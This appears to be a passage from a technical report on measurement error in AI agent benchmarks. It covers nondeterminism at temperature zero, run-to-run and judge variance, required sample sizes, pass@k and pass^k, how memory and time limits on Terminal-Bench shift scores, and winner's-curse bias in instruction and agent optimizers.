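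A tiny rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but this happens often. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Over 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point across the combinations when it used a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers. In one divergence, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

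Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of additions varies because parallel threads finish at different times. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because repeating a calculation on an identical batch gives exactly the same result. When He and colleagues substituted code that adds in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for their explanation that the order depends on batch size, while the experiments with different processors and batch sizes fit either explanation. The substituted code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload. Fixing the random seed does not remove this variation because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

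### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

An agent turns these small differences into large ones because everything it writes becomes input to its next step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two agent harnesses, which they call scaffolds, at temperature zero and at the temperature each model's developer recommends. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

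The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. At temperature zero, the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and three of the six were above 1.5. Temperature zero never gave a lower standard deviation than the recommended temperature, although ten runs are too few to establish that it gave a higher one. It also changed how well the agent performed. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same agent harness.

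Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler agent harness, the median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of temperature-zero runs, another model had to add a method to Django, a Python web framework. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

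Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to increase the variation, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. Longer tasks could plausibly make the agent's actions vary more, but the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25 regardless of task length.

Variation between identical runs comes from tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

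A smaller benchmark averages out less of this variation. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies an average per-task variance of about 0.11, which would give a standard deviation of about 3.6 points on 89 tasks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated evaluations of agents produced by optimizers, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench.

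Variation of this size doesn't change the ranking when the agents' scores are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times each on the same software-optimization tasks. The leading agent scored from 32.7% to 40.2% but came first every time. The same variation can easily reverse the order of an optimizer's candidates, which are often only a few points apart.

### Tasks, runs and judges

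Three kinds of chance affect a recorded score: which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, how the agent happened to act, and how the judge happened to grade. Suppose there are n independent tasks, the agent attempts each one K times, and a judge grades each attempt J times. Then

> variance of the average score = (V_task + V_run/K + V_judge/(K × J)) / n.

V_task measures how much the agent's success rate varies between tasks. V_run measures how much its results vary between attempts at one task, and V_judge measures how much the verdict varies when the judge grades the same attempt repeatedly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the formula for tasks and runs, and V_judge extends it in the same way.

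Repeated runs reduce the agent's part of the variance, and also the judge's part if the judge grades each new attempt independently. Grading the same attempts again reduces only the judge's part. Only adding tasks reduces V_task/n. The formula leaves out any consistent bias in the judge.

Random variation in the judge's grading is sometimes small but not always negligible. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses three judge models together, regenerating the tested model's answers contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading them. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), complete reruns of two agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, and regrading fixed attempts gave 0.95 and 0.79. These standard deviations are rough because each comes from only three repeats and the agents' settings differed, but regrading alone clearly changed the score.

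Someone who cares only about an agent's performance on the tasks in a benchmark can ignore the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Most people want to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that, for this purpose, error bars based only on repeated runs are wrong. It gives the example of two deterministic models, one correct on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. Their scores would never change between runs, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

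In the 60,000-run study, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those runs could show which agent is better on these 500 repairs, but not which is better on software repairs in general.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured average and the average over unlimited tasks and runs. For one run of n independent pass-or-fail tasks with pass rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 89 tasks and a pass rate of 50%,

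> standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 89) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 40% to 60%. The interval is wider if the tasks are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

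Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty. Some tasks are hard for both agents and some are easy for both, and subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task removes this shared difficulty. In symbols,

> Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the two agents' results on a task. The covariance is positive when the agents tend to pass the same tasks, so the difference varies less than it would on two separate sets of tasks.

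In VeRO's 89-attempt run on Terminal-Bench, the agent gained ten tasks and lost seven, for a net gain of 3.4 points. Pairing the results task by task reduces the standard error of the difference to 4.6 points, from 7.0 when the two scores are treated as separate samples. Even with pairing, the gain is smaller than one standard error, so this run provides almost no evidence that the agent improved.

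The same reasoning gives the number of tasks to plan for. Suppose the paired difference has a variance of 0.1 per task, and the test should detect a true gain of 3 points 80% of the time while raising a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. These rates correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors, so

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 870 independent paired tasks.

For pass-or-fail results and a small gain, the variance of the paired difference is close to the share of tasks on which the two agents' results differ, so a variance of 0.1 means they differ on about one task in ten. In the VeRO run they differed on 17 of 89 tasks, a variance of 0.19, which would raise the number of tasks required to about 1,650. Even at a variance of 0.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more. These estimates apply to two agents fixed in advance,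 because choosing the best of several candidates with noisy scores adds bias.

Repeating runs can reduce the number of tasks needed, but only up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.08 of the 0.1 variance comes from chance in the two agents' runs and 0.02 from lasting differences in which tasks suit each agent. With five runs per task, the variance falls to 0.02 + 0.08/5 = 0.036, and about 310 tasks are enough. Even with unlimited runs, about 170 tasks are still needed. Five runs on 310 tasks come to 1,550 runs per agent, compared with 870 for single runs on new tasks, so new tasks are the better use of a budget when they are available.

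Repeating runs is often worthwhile. Wang found that chance in the runs usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of tasks does. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from the runs. An optimizer's candidates are also closely related, so repeated runs probably help when comparing them too.

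Repeated runs of the same task are not independent tasks, and counting them that way makes the standard error too small. Ten runs of 89 tasks produce 890 results, and treating these as 890 independent tasks at a 50% pass rate gives a standard error of 1.7 points. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as in one of Miller's examples, the correct figure is 3.4 points, and more repeats cannot bring it below 3.1. If an agent always acts identically, the last nine runs add no information. Averaging each task's results first, then calculating the standard error from the 89 averages, corrects the problem.

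### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs also provide information that an average score hides. *pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent passed a task c times in m runs, the estimates for that task are

> pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

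where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task passed in 4 of 10 runs, pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%, and pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this estimate of pass@k because the simpler 1 − (1 − c/m)ᵏ is too low on average. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, and found that even the best agents of the time completed fewer than a quarter of retail tasks eight times out of eight.

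Two of the combinations in the 60,000-run study show how far apart these measures can be:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The first column does not determine the last two. If Devstral-2 had a 63.5% chance of passing each task on every attempt, it would pass all five attempts only 10% of the time and at least one 99% of the time. The actual figures are much closer together because Devstral-2 nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

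Two candidates can therefore have the same pass@1 and suit different uses. If one always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an even chance of passing any task on each attempt, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The consistent candidate also has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 50%, while the variable one has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%.

For an agent that will run once per task, pass@1 is the right measure, and these two candidates score equally on it. The variable candidate scores higher on pass@k, which is the right measure when retries take little time or money and a reliable check, such as a good test suite, can identify a correct attempt. The consistent candidate scores higher on pass^k, which is the better measure for a customer-service agent that has to handle the same request correctly every time.

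## How computing infrastructure changes scores

*Infrastructure variance* is variation in score caused by computing conditions such as memory, time limits, machine load or network access. Unlike run-to-run variance, it can move every score in the same direction. If a memory limit lowers an agent's score by five points, the average of ten more runs under that limit will also be about five points too low. Infrastructure variance is the term for changed computing conditions in the identity for measured gain, and it is zero only if the starting agent and the final candidate run under the same conditions.

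Some conditions, such as the load on a model provider's servers, change from day to day. Runs on the same day share that day's conditions, so they are not fully independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chance in the runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that differences between days have one of 2 points. For K runs spread evenly over D days,

> standard deviation of the average = √(1.5²/K + 2²/D).

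Ten runs on one day give an error of 2.1 points, compared with 0.8 points when the runs are on ten different days. A fixed memory limit is worse, because its effect remains no matter how many days the runs cover.

### Guaranteed allocation and hard limit

Agents that work at a command line usually run in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and a share of a machine's memory and processors. The software that runs containers takes two memory settings: the *guaranteed allocation*, which it reserves for the container in advance, and the *hard limit*, at which it kills the container. Suppose both are 4 GB, and an agent needs 3.5 GB for most of its work but 4.1 GB for one second while it installs a package. The software would kill the container during that second, ending the attempt. With the same allocation and a hard limit of 12 GB, the agent would carry on.

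Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks. Anthropic's cluster used each task's published resource specification as both the allocation and the hard limit, while the leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

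In an experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict rule to no cap. The Claude model, the agent harness and the tasks stayed the same. The table shows three of the six settings.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: exactly the specification | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
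| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

As resources increased to three times the specification, the error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the success rate did not clearly change. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had passed, that would account for only 1.6 points of the increase. Apart from any effect of chance, the rest must have come from attempts that would otherwise have finished but failed. With more memory, the agent could install large packages and run memory-intensive processes and test suites.

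Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied. It has not rigorously tested models from other companies. Anthropic also tested 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose with each increase in memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these software repairs need less memory. The difference may also be partly chance, because its standard error is about 1 point if these runs vary as much as those in Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000-run study.

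### When extra memory makes a task easier

Anthropic distinguishes two effects of headroom, meaning resources above the specification. Moderate headroom prevents spurious failures by letting an attempt survive a brief spike in resource use. More headroom makes the benchmark easier by letting approaches succeed that could not have worked before. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic puts the boundary between these effects at about three times the specification. It recommends that benchmarks publish both an allocation and a hard limit for each task, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

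This rule's weakness is that "no more than noise" depends on the number of runs. A small experiment has wide error bars, so a hard limit could pass the rule there but fail it in a larger experiment. Here a difference of about 2 points counted as noise, but a real effect of that size would be as large as some of the gains that papers report for optimizers.

The task bn-fit-modify, which asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network (a representation of how variables depend on one another), shows how memory limits can favour one strategy over another. Some models start by installing many Python data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container crashes during installation, before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models implement the mathematics with only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches may reflect an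 equally good understanding of the problem.

Either setting can be appropriate. Someone who plans to run an agent on small, cheap machines has good reason to test it under tight limits. The true success rate q is always specific to a set of conditions, and it is useful to measure it under the conditions in which the agent will work.

More hardware can even cause failures. In one Terminal-Bench task, parallel software builds ran out of memory when the container could see too many processor cores, and the AI company Z.ai fixed this by capping the visible cores. Z.ai also installed a missing system utility whose absence crashed the coding agent Claude Code. It reported that its environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

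### Time limits

A time limit can affect scores more than memory does. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Eight of these had provided too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. The original contributors had based the limits on their own resource use. Buchanan's team, which led the repair, raised the overly tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need.

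Buchanan and colleagues then tested the effect of giving agents much more time. On version 2.1 with its normal time limits, more than half of failed attempts ended in a timeout. They ran OpenAI's models in both OpenAI's own agent harness, Codex, and the benchmark's baseline harness, Terminus-2. With the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. With limits 32 times as long, most of that lead disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the lead shrank from 30 points to 5. They conclude that Codex led mostly because it was faster, since Terminus-2 could solve nearly as many tasks when given more time. This conclusion is fairly secure because only the time limit changed.

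In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2 in one agent harness, five times with the time and memory limits and five times with both removed. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | +11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | +9.4 |
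| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | +2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | +0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues summarize the effect as 5 to 10 points. This slightly overstates the gains, which averaged 5.6 points and were below 5 for six of the 13 models. The variation in gains between models matters more for comparisons. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were practically tied when the limits applied but 8 points apart without them.

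Most of the gains came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out, and the paper names five. Five tasks out of 89 can add at most 5.6 points, so GPT-5.2 must have gained on others too. Version 2.1 later repaired all five, giving three of them more memory. Some of this effect therefore came from faulty task settings that a more carefully calibrated benchmark would not have.

A time limit has little effect on scores if the agent normally finishes well within it. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, scores fell steeply on a company-research task with a one-minute limit. Without a limit, the slowest tenth of answers had taken about three minutes or longer. On a second task, writing business briefs, a five-minute limit did not meaningfully lower scores, because 90% of the answers took less than two minutes.

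### Server load, delays and outside services

The evidence on other conditions is weaker, and response delay is the best measured. *ARE* (2025) reports a test on Gaia2, a benchmark in which some tasks require the agent to act at the right time. In one mode, the simulated clock advanced by one second for each action, however long the model took to produce it. Scores were higher than with real delays, and the difference was much larger for models that reason at length before acting. The paper also mentions lower scores when providers limited the rate of requests, but omits those results because they were not reproducible.

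Anthropic observed anecdotally that pass rates varied with the time of day. It suspects that traffic on the model's servers was responsible but has not measured the effect. Providers can also change a model's speed at any time, so *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly agents operate a computer, warns that its reported times reflect conditions at the time of testing. Under a time limit, a slower service can lower an agent's score even when the agent's code and model are unchanged.

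Running many attempts at once can also cause problems, though researchers have not measured how much it changes scores. Gupta and colleagues saw in their logs that tasks on the same machine share its network connection, so downloads take longer and leave the agent less time for the problem. A provider's cap on tokens per minute has a similar effect when many agents share it. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), the benchmark reviewer Justin Bauer describes running reference solutions and graders in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run would have missed. These reports are good evidence that load can make an attempt fail. A slow connection can hurt a score, as it did for the copy of OpenCode in *HarnessOpt-Bench* that kept timing out.

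Scores can also shift when outside services change. Buchanan and colleagues found that changes to software packages, public APIs or web pages after Terminal-Bench's release had affected 12 of its 28 repaired tasks; the May announcement had counted nine. Such changes can raise scores as well as lower them. On a task called overfull-hbox, a broken build left the grader without its reference answer, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. After the repair, the average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

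### Which failures count

Published rules differ on how to score an attempt that ends early. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, including those the infrastructure caused. *SpecPath* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, counts a timeout as a failure but excludes attempts lost to the model provider or the test system from the score and counts them separately. *Accelerate Bench* has a similar rule but still scores an agent that exhausts its own memory. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, also excludes attempts that time out and repeats them until one finishes cleanly.

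The same agent can get very different scores depending on how the evaluation harness handles timeouts. Suppose an agent times out on half of its attempts and passes 80% of the rest. It scores 40% if timeouts count as failures and 80% if the harness repeats them. If timeouts are repeated, an optimizer could raise the score by making the agent more thorough and much slower, even if users with a deadline got fewer finished tasks.

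In their analysis of how attempts ended, Buchanan and colleagues kept only passes, wrong answers and timeouts. The infrastructure errors they removed made up about 27% of all attempts. If an edit changes which attempts crash, it also changes which attempts are included in the average.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 reset its limits

The third version of the benchmark, released in July 2026 with 74 new tasks, still had limits that were too tight. According to Snorkel AI, agents failed some tasks that they could have completed with a larger budget. The Terminal-Bench team addressed this in version 4.0, released in August. Following Anthropic's method, it ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose settings that did not affect the final results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, and the team also raised processor and memory limits.

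The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Most of the remaining errors occur because the model refuses the task or exceeds its maximum output length. The team did not publish a figure for how much the new resources alone changed scores.

Comparing the scores that Terminal-Bench published for version 3.0 with those listed for 4.0 in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* overview does not fill the gap:

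| Model and agent harness | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The new version also dropped eight tasks and revised about 20 others, and the runs may have used different reasoning settings. The rise for Fable 5 is too large to be only run-to-run variation, but nobody can tell from these numbers how much of it came from the longer limits.

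The eight-hour limit also reflects a different aim from Anthropic's, which was to keep some pressure on resources. An agent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 can be very slow without losing points. Longer limits may also affect agents that never reach them. In version 3.0, the instructions stated each agent's time limit, so a longer limit also changed the prompt. An agent that expects to have eight hours may check its work more carefully, although this is an inference that the team did not test.

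The benchmark's version numbers now show whether old results are still usable. A new first number means that everyone has to run the agents again, and any change to the agents' resources raises that number. A change to the grader requires only regrading the saved results, and a change to the documentation requires nothing. An optimizer's starting score from version 3.0 therefore can't be used as a baseline for a candidate that ran on 4.0.

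### False gains in an optimization loop

The pass rates in this example are invented and given in percent. The final candidate is slightly worse than the starting agent under both sets of limits.

| | Strict limits | Generous limits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50 | 56 |
| Final candidate | 48 | 54 |

If the loop scores the starting agent under strict limits and the candidate under generous ones, it reports a gain of 54 − 50 = 4 points. In the identity, this is the sum of a real gain of −2 points and a +6-point effect from the changed limits, which equals the largest shift in Anthropic's experiment. Running each agent ten times under its own limits would only make the false gain look more certain.

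The starting agent and the candidates can be scored under different conditions without anyone intending it. The starting score may come from a leaderboard whose provider enforces limits more loosely or more strictly, as Anthropic discovered. An engineer may see the first crashes and increase the memory halfway through a search. The starting agent may run alone and the candidates in parallel, which would lower the candidates' scores and hide a real gain. Ursekar and colleagues list the instability of public model APIs among the things VeRO does not control.

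The remedy is to run the starting agent again under the candidate's conditions, preferably alternating runs of the two so that a slow hour affects both. In the example, the candidate would score 54 and the starting agent 56, revealing the loss. Alternating also helps during the search, because when conditions fluctuate, a loop that keeps the highest score tends to keep candidates that happened to run at a good time.

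### Fitting an agent to one machine

Testing under identical conditions removes the false gain, but an optimizer can still produce an agent that is better only under those conditions. Suppose the traces show containers being killed while the agent installs packages, as on bn-fit-modify. The optimizer could reasonably add an instruction to avoid large packages. This would raise the score under the strict memory limit, but with more memory the instruction would not help and could hurt performance on tasks where those packages are useful.

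Testing on a machine with ample resources encourages edits that make an agent use more of them. An agent that makes more attempts in parallel, like the one Claude Opus 5 built in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, sends more requests to the model at once. On a busy server with a short time limit, it might do worse than the version it replaced.

No published experiment seems to run the same optimizer under two sets of limits, so this is an inference from experiments on fixed agents. The results for Codex and Terminus-2 suggest how large the effect could be. If an optimizer had made Terminus-2 as fast as Codex, the measured gain for GPT-5.4 would have been about 20 points under the normal time limit, and most of it would have disappeared under the longest one.

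Gupta and colleagues tried one edit of this kind by hand. They let the agent send several commands in each turn, which saves time because the model responds less often. They report, without giving figures, that under the benchmark's limits this helped Gemini and Grok models, but it made Claude models reason more and was not a consistent improvement.

Some results from earlier optimizers may also depend on the time limit. VeRO's Terminal-Bench run with files ended with more timeouts but no increase in passes, and the finished agent in *Agentic Harness Engineering* lost time to repeated checking. With longer limits, both agents might have scored higher, and the optimizers might have kept different edits.

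Fitting an agent to a machine's limits is not grader gaming. An agent that learns to work within 4 GB of memory is better for anyone who has 4 GB, and an agent that finishes in half the time is often worth having even if it solves no additional problems. But the measured gain may not carry over to other conditions. Checking this requires scoring both the starting agent and the final candidate under the limits expected in use.

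## Selection error: why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

Selecting the best-scoring agent still produces false gains when every agent is scored under the same conditions. An optimizer keeps the candidate with the highest score, and the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. This upward bias is called *selection error*, or the winner's curse.

Suppose an optimizer makes eight edits that have no effect, so all eight candidates are as good as the starting agent. Each candidate runs once on 89 tasks, and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs imply for a benchmark of that size. The highest of the eight scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the true value, so the loop shows a gain of about 5 points. The false gain would be 2 points with two candidates and 9 with 100.

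The false gain in this example involves no cheating or grading errors. Running the winner again would expose it, because the second score isn't selected for being high. But if an edit happens to suit these particular 89 tasks, its advantage will reappear on every rerun and disappear only on new tasks.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their simplest example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, someone compares three options that are all worth zero, using unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because a clearly better option can win without a lucky estimate. Their 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's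 Curse* replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern remained.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculated the size of the effect for optimization loops. At each step, their loop has a current version, the *incumbent*, and K new candidates. It scores them all on the same n items, the *selection set*, which serves as a validation set. For each candidate,

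> measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

The shared error comes largely from luck in the incumbent's score, which the loop subtracts from every candidate's score. It moves all K measured gains by the same amount, so it can't change which candidate wins. The true gains have standard deviation s, the candidates' own errors have standard deviation e, and both follow a normal distribution. The result then takes three steps:

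1. The measured gains vary between candidates with variance σ² = s² + e². The highest of K independent normal values lies on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is therefore σκ on average.
2. On average, only a fraction h² = s²/σ² of a measured lead is real. Gao and colleagues' formula for grader error has the same fraction, with the grader's mistakes in place of sampling noise. The winner's real lead is therefore h²σκ on average.
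3. The rest of the lead is luck, so

> expected overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ.

The shared error drops out because it averages zero on a fresh selection set, meaning one that played no part in choosing the incumbent.

Suppose four candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, and e² = 0.05/n, with scores written as fractions. This noise level is within the range that Hu and Tang measured for rewrites of an instruction. All columns after the first are in percentage points.

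| Items (n) | Noise (e) | Winner's measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Using the larger set makes the reported score more accurate and also leads to a better choice of candidate, though only by one point. Trying more candidates on a small set raises the best score mostly through luck. With 16 candidates and 16 items, the real lead rises from 0.7 to 1.2 points, while the overstatement rises from 5.4 to 9.3.

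The formula applies to the best-scoring candidate whether or not the loop accepts it. Under the usual rule, *greedy acceptance*, the loop replaces the incumbent whenever the best candidate's measured gain is above zero. Accepting only apparent gains increases the bias if most edits are harmful. For example, an edit that lowers the true score by 5.6 points, measured with noise of 5.6 points, still scores above the incumbent 16% of the time. When it does, it appears to gain about 3 points. Harmful edits were common in Hu and Tang's experiments, where only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent.

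The formula was checked by choosing winners on one part of a large set of items and scoring them again on the rest. The real share of a winner's lead differed from the predicted share by 6 percentage points on average. With 16 items, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%. The inputs to the prediction came from the same data, so the result is better evidence for the form of the equation than for being able to predict the bias in advance.

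### Reported and real gains of instruction optimizers

Hu and Tang also ran a pre-registered study, writing down its design and hypotheses before the first run. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round and greedy acceptance. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). All three are single-step tasks that don't involve a tool-using agent.

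Each run ended with a test of the final instruction on 600 items that the loop had never used. With 16 selection items, the final selection score exceeded this held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, selection scores rose by 12.5 points in the loops with 16 items, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

They found the same problem in GEPA and MIPROv2, another established optimizer, which writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and searches among them. Each row below averages five runs, and gains are in percentage points.

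| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these results apply to the validation scores that GEPA uses to choose a program, not to its published gains. The instruction that GEPA chose on TREC (first row) was overrated, but its real improvement over the original was still 19 points.

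Only part of the 20-point overstatement in that row comes from choosing a lucky winner. The final program's validation score was 14 points above its held-out accuracy. The other points arose because the small validation sets happened to be hard for the starting program, which made its score too low. On Banking77, the validation sets happened to be easy for the starting program, which hid part of the inflation in the final program's score.

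Starting from a good instruction leaves less room for real improvement but does little to reduce false gains. When Hu and Tang restarted the loop from an instruction that a newer Qwen model had already optimized, the reported gains in runs with 16 items averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes averaged −1.5 and +0.2. The averages cover eight runs per task, four of which they added after seeing the first results.

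### Reusing the selection set

The formula assumes a fresh selection set at every step, but most loops use the same one throughout. The lucky error that helped the incumbent win then stays in its score, and the next winner's error can add to it. In the pre-registered greedy runs with 16 items, the incumbent's score, relative to the starting instruction, was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 items, it was only 1.7 points too high in the last ten rounds.

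The growth slows, and Hu and Tang suggest *lock-in* as a possible reason. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60% but it scored 74% on the selection set. A new candidate with a true accuracy of 65% will probably score near 65% and lose. Every later candidate has to beat the incumbent's lucky 74%, which is easier for a close rewrite that gets the same lucky items right.

Their data fit this explanation without proving it. The share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten. The share that beat it on held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loops rejected real improvements. But nearly all of the apparent gains in the last ten rounds were smaller than 1.8 points, about the error of the held-out measurement, so they may have been noise. Lock-in can also protect a loop, because harmful edits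 have to clear the same threshold.

### Selection error in agents

Evidence from agents with tools is more recent and harder to interpret. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, 162 of the 180 runs had a validation score, and in 115 of them the final candidate's test score was below the run's best validation score. Without any bias, one would expect this in about half the runs. Because the validation and test sets contain different tasks, Ursekar and colleagues conclude only that the best visible score is optimistic. Each benchmark has one fixed split between validation and test tasks, so a test set that happened to be harder would lower the test scores of up to 45 runs together. Comparing the starting agent's scores on the two sets would help distinguish selection error from a harder test set.

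Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, tested this more directly. They had three optimizers, GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, rewrite an agent's skill for Terminal-Bench 2.1, customer service and business workflows. The optimizers chose among candidates on at most 30 tasks, and on only nine for Terminal-Bench. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the target model, GEPA and SkillOpt reported gains of 3 to 17 points. On the test tasks, the average success rate of all 16 skills learned with two target models was 0.1 points higher than the original skill's.

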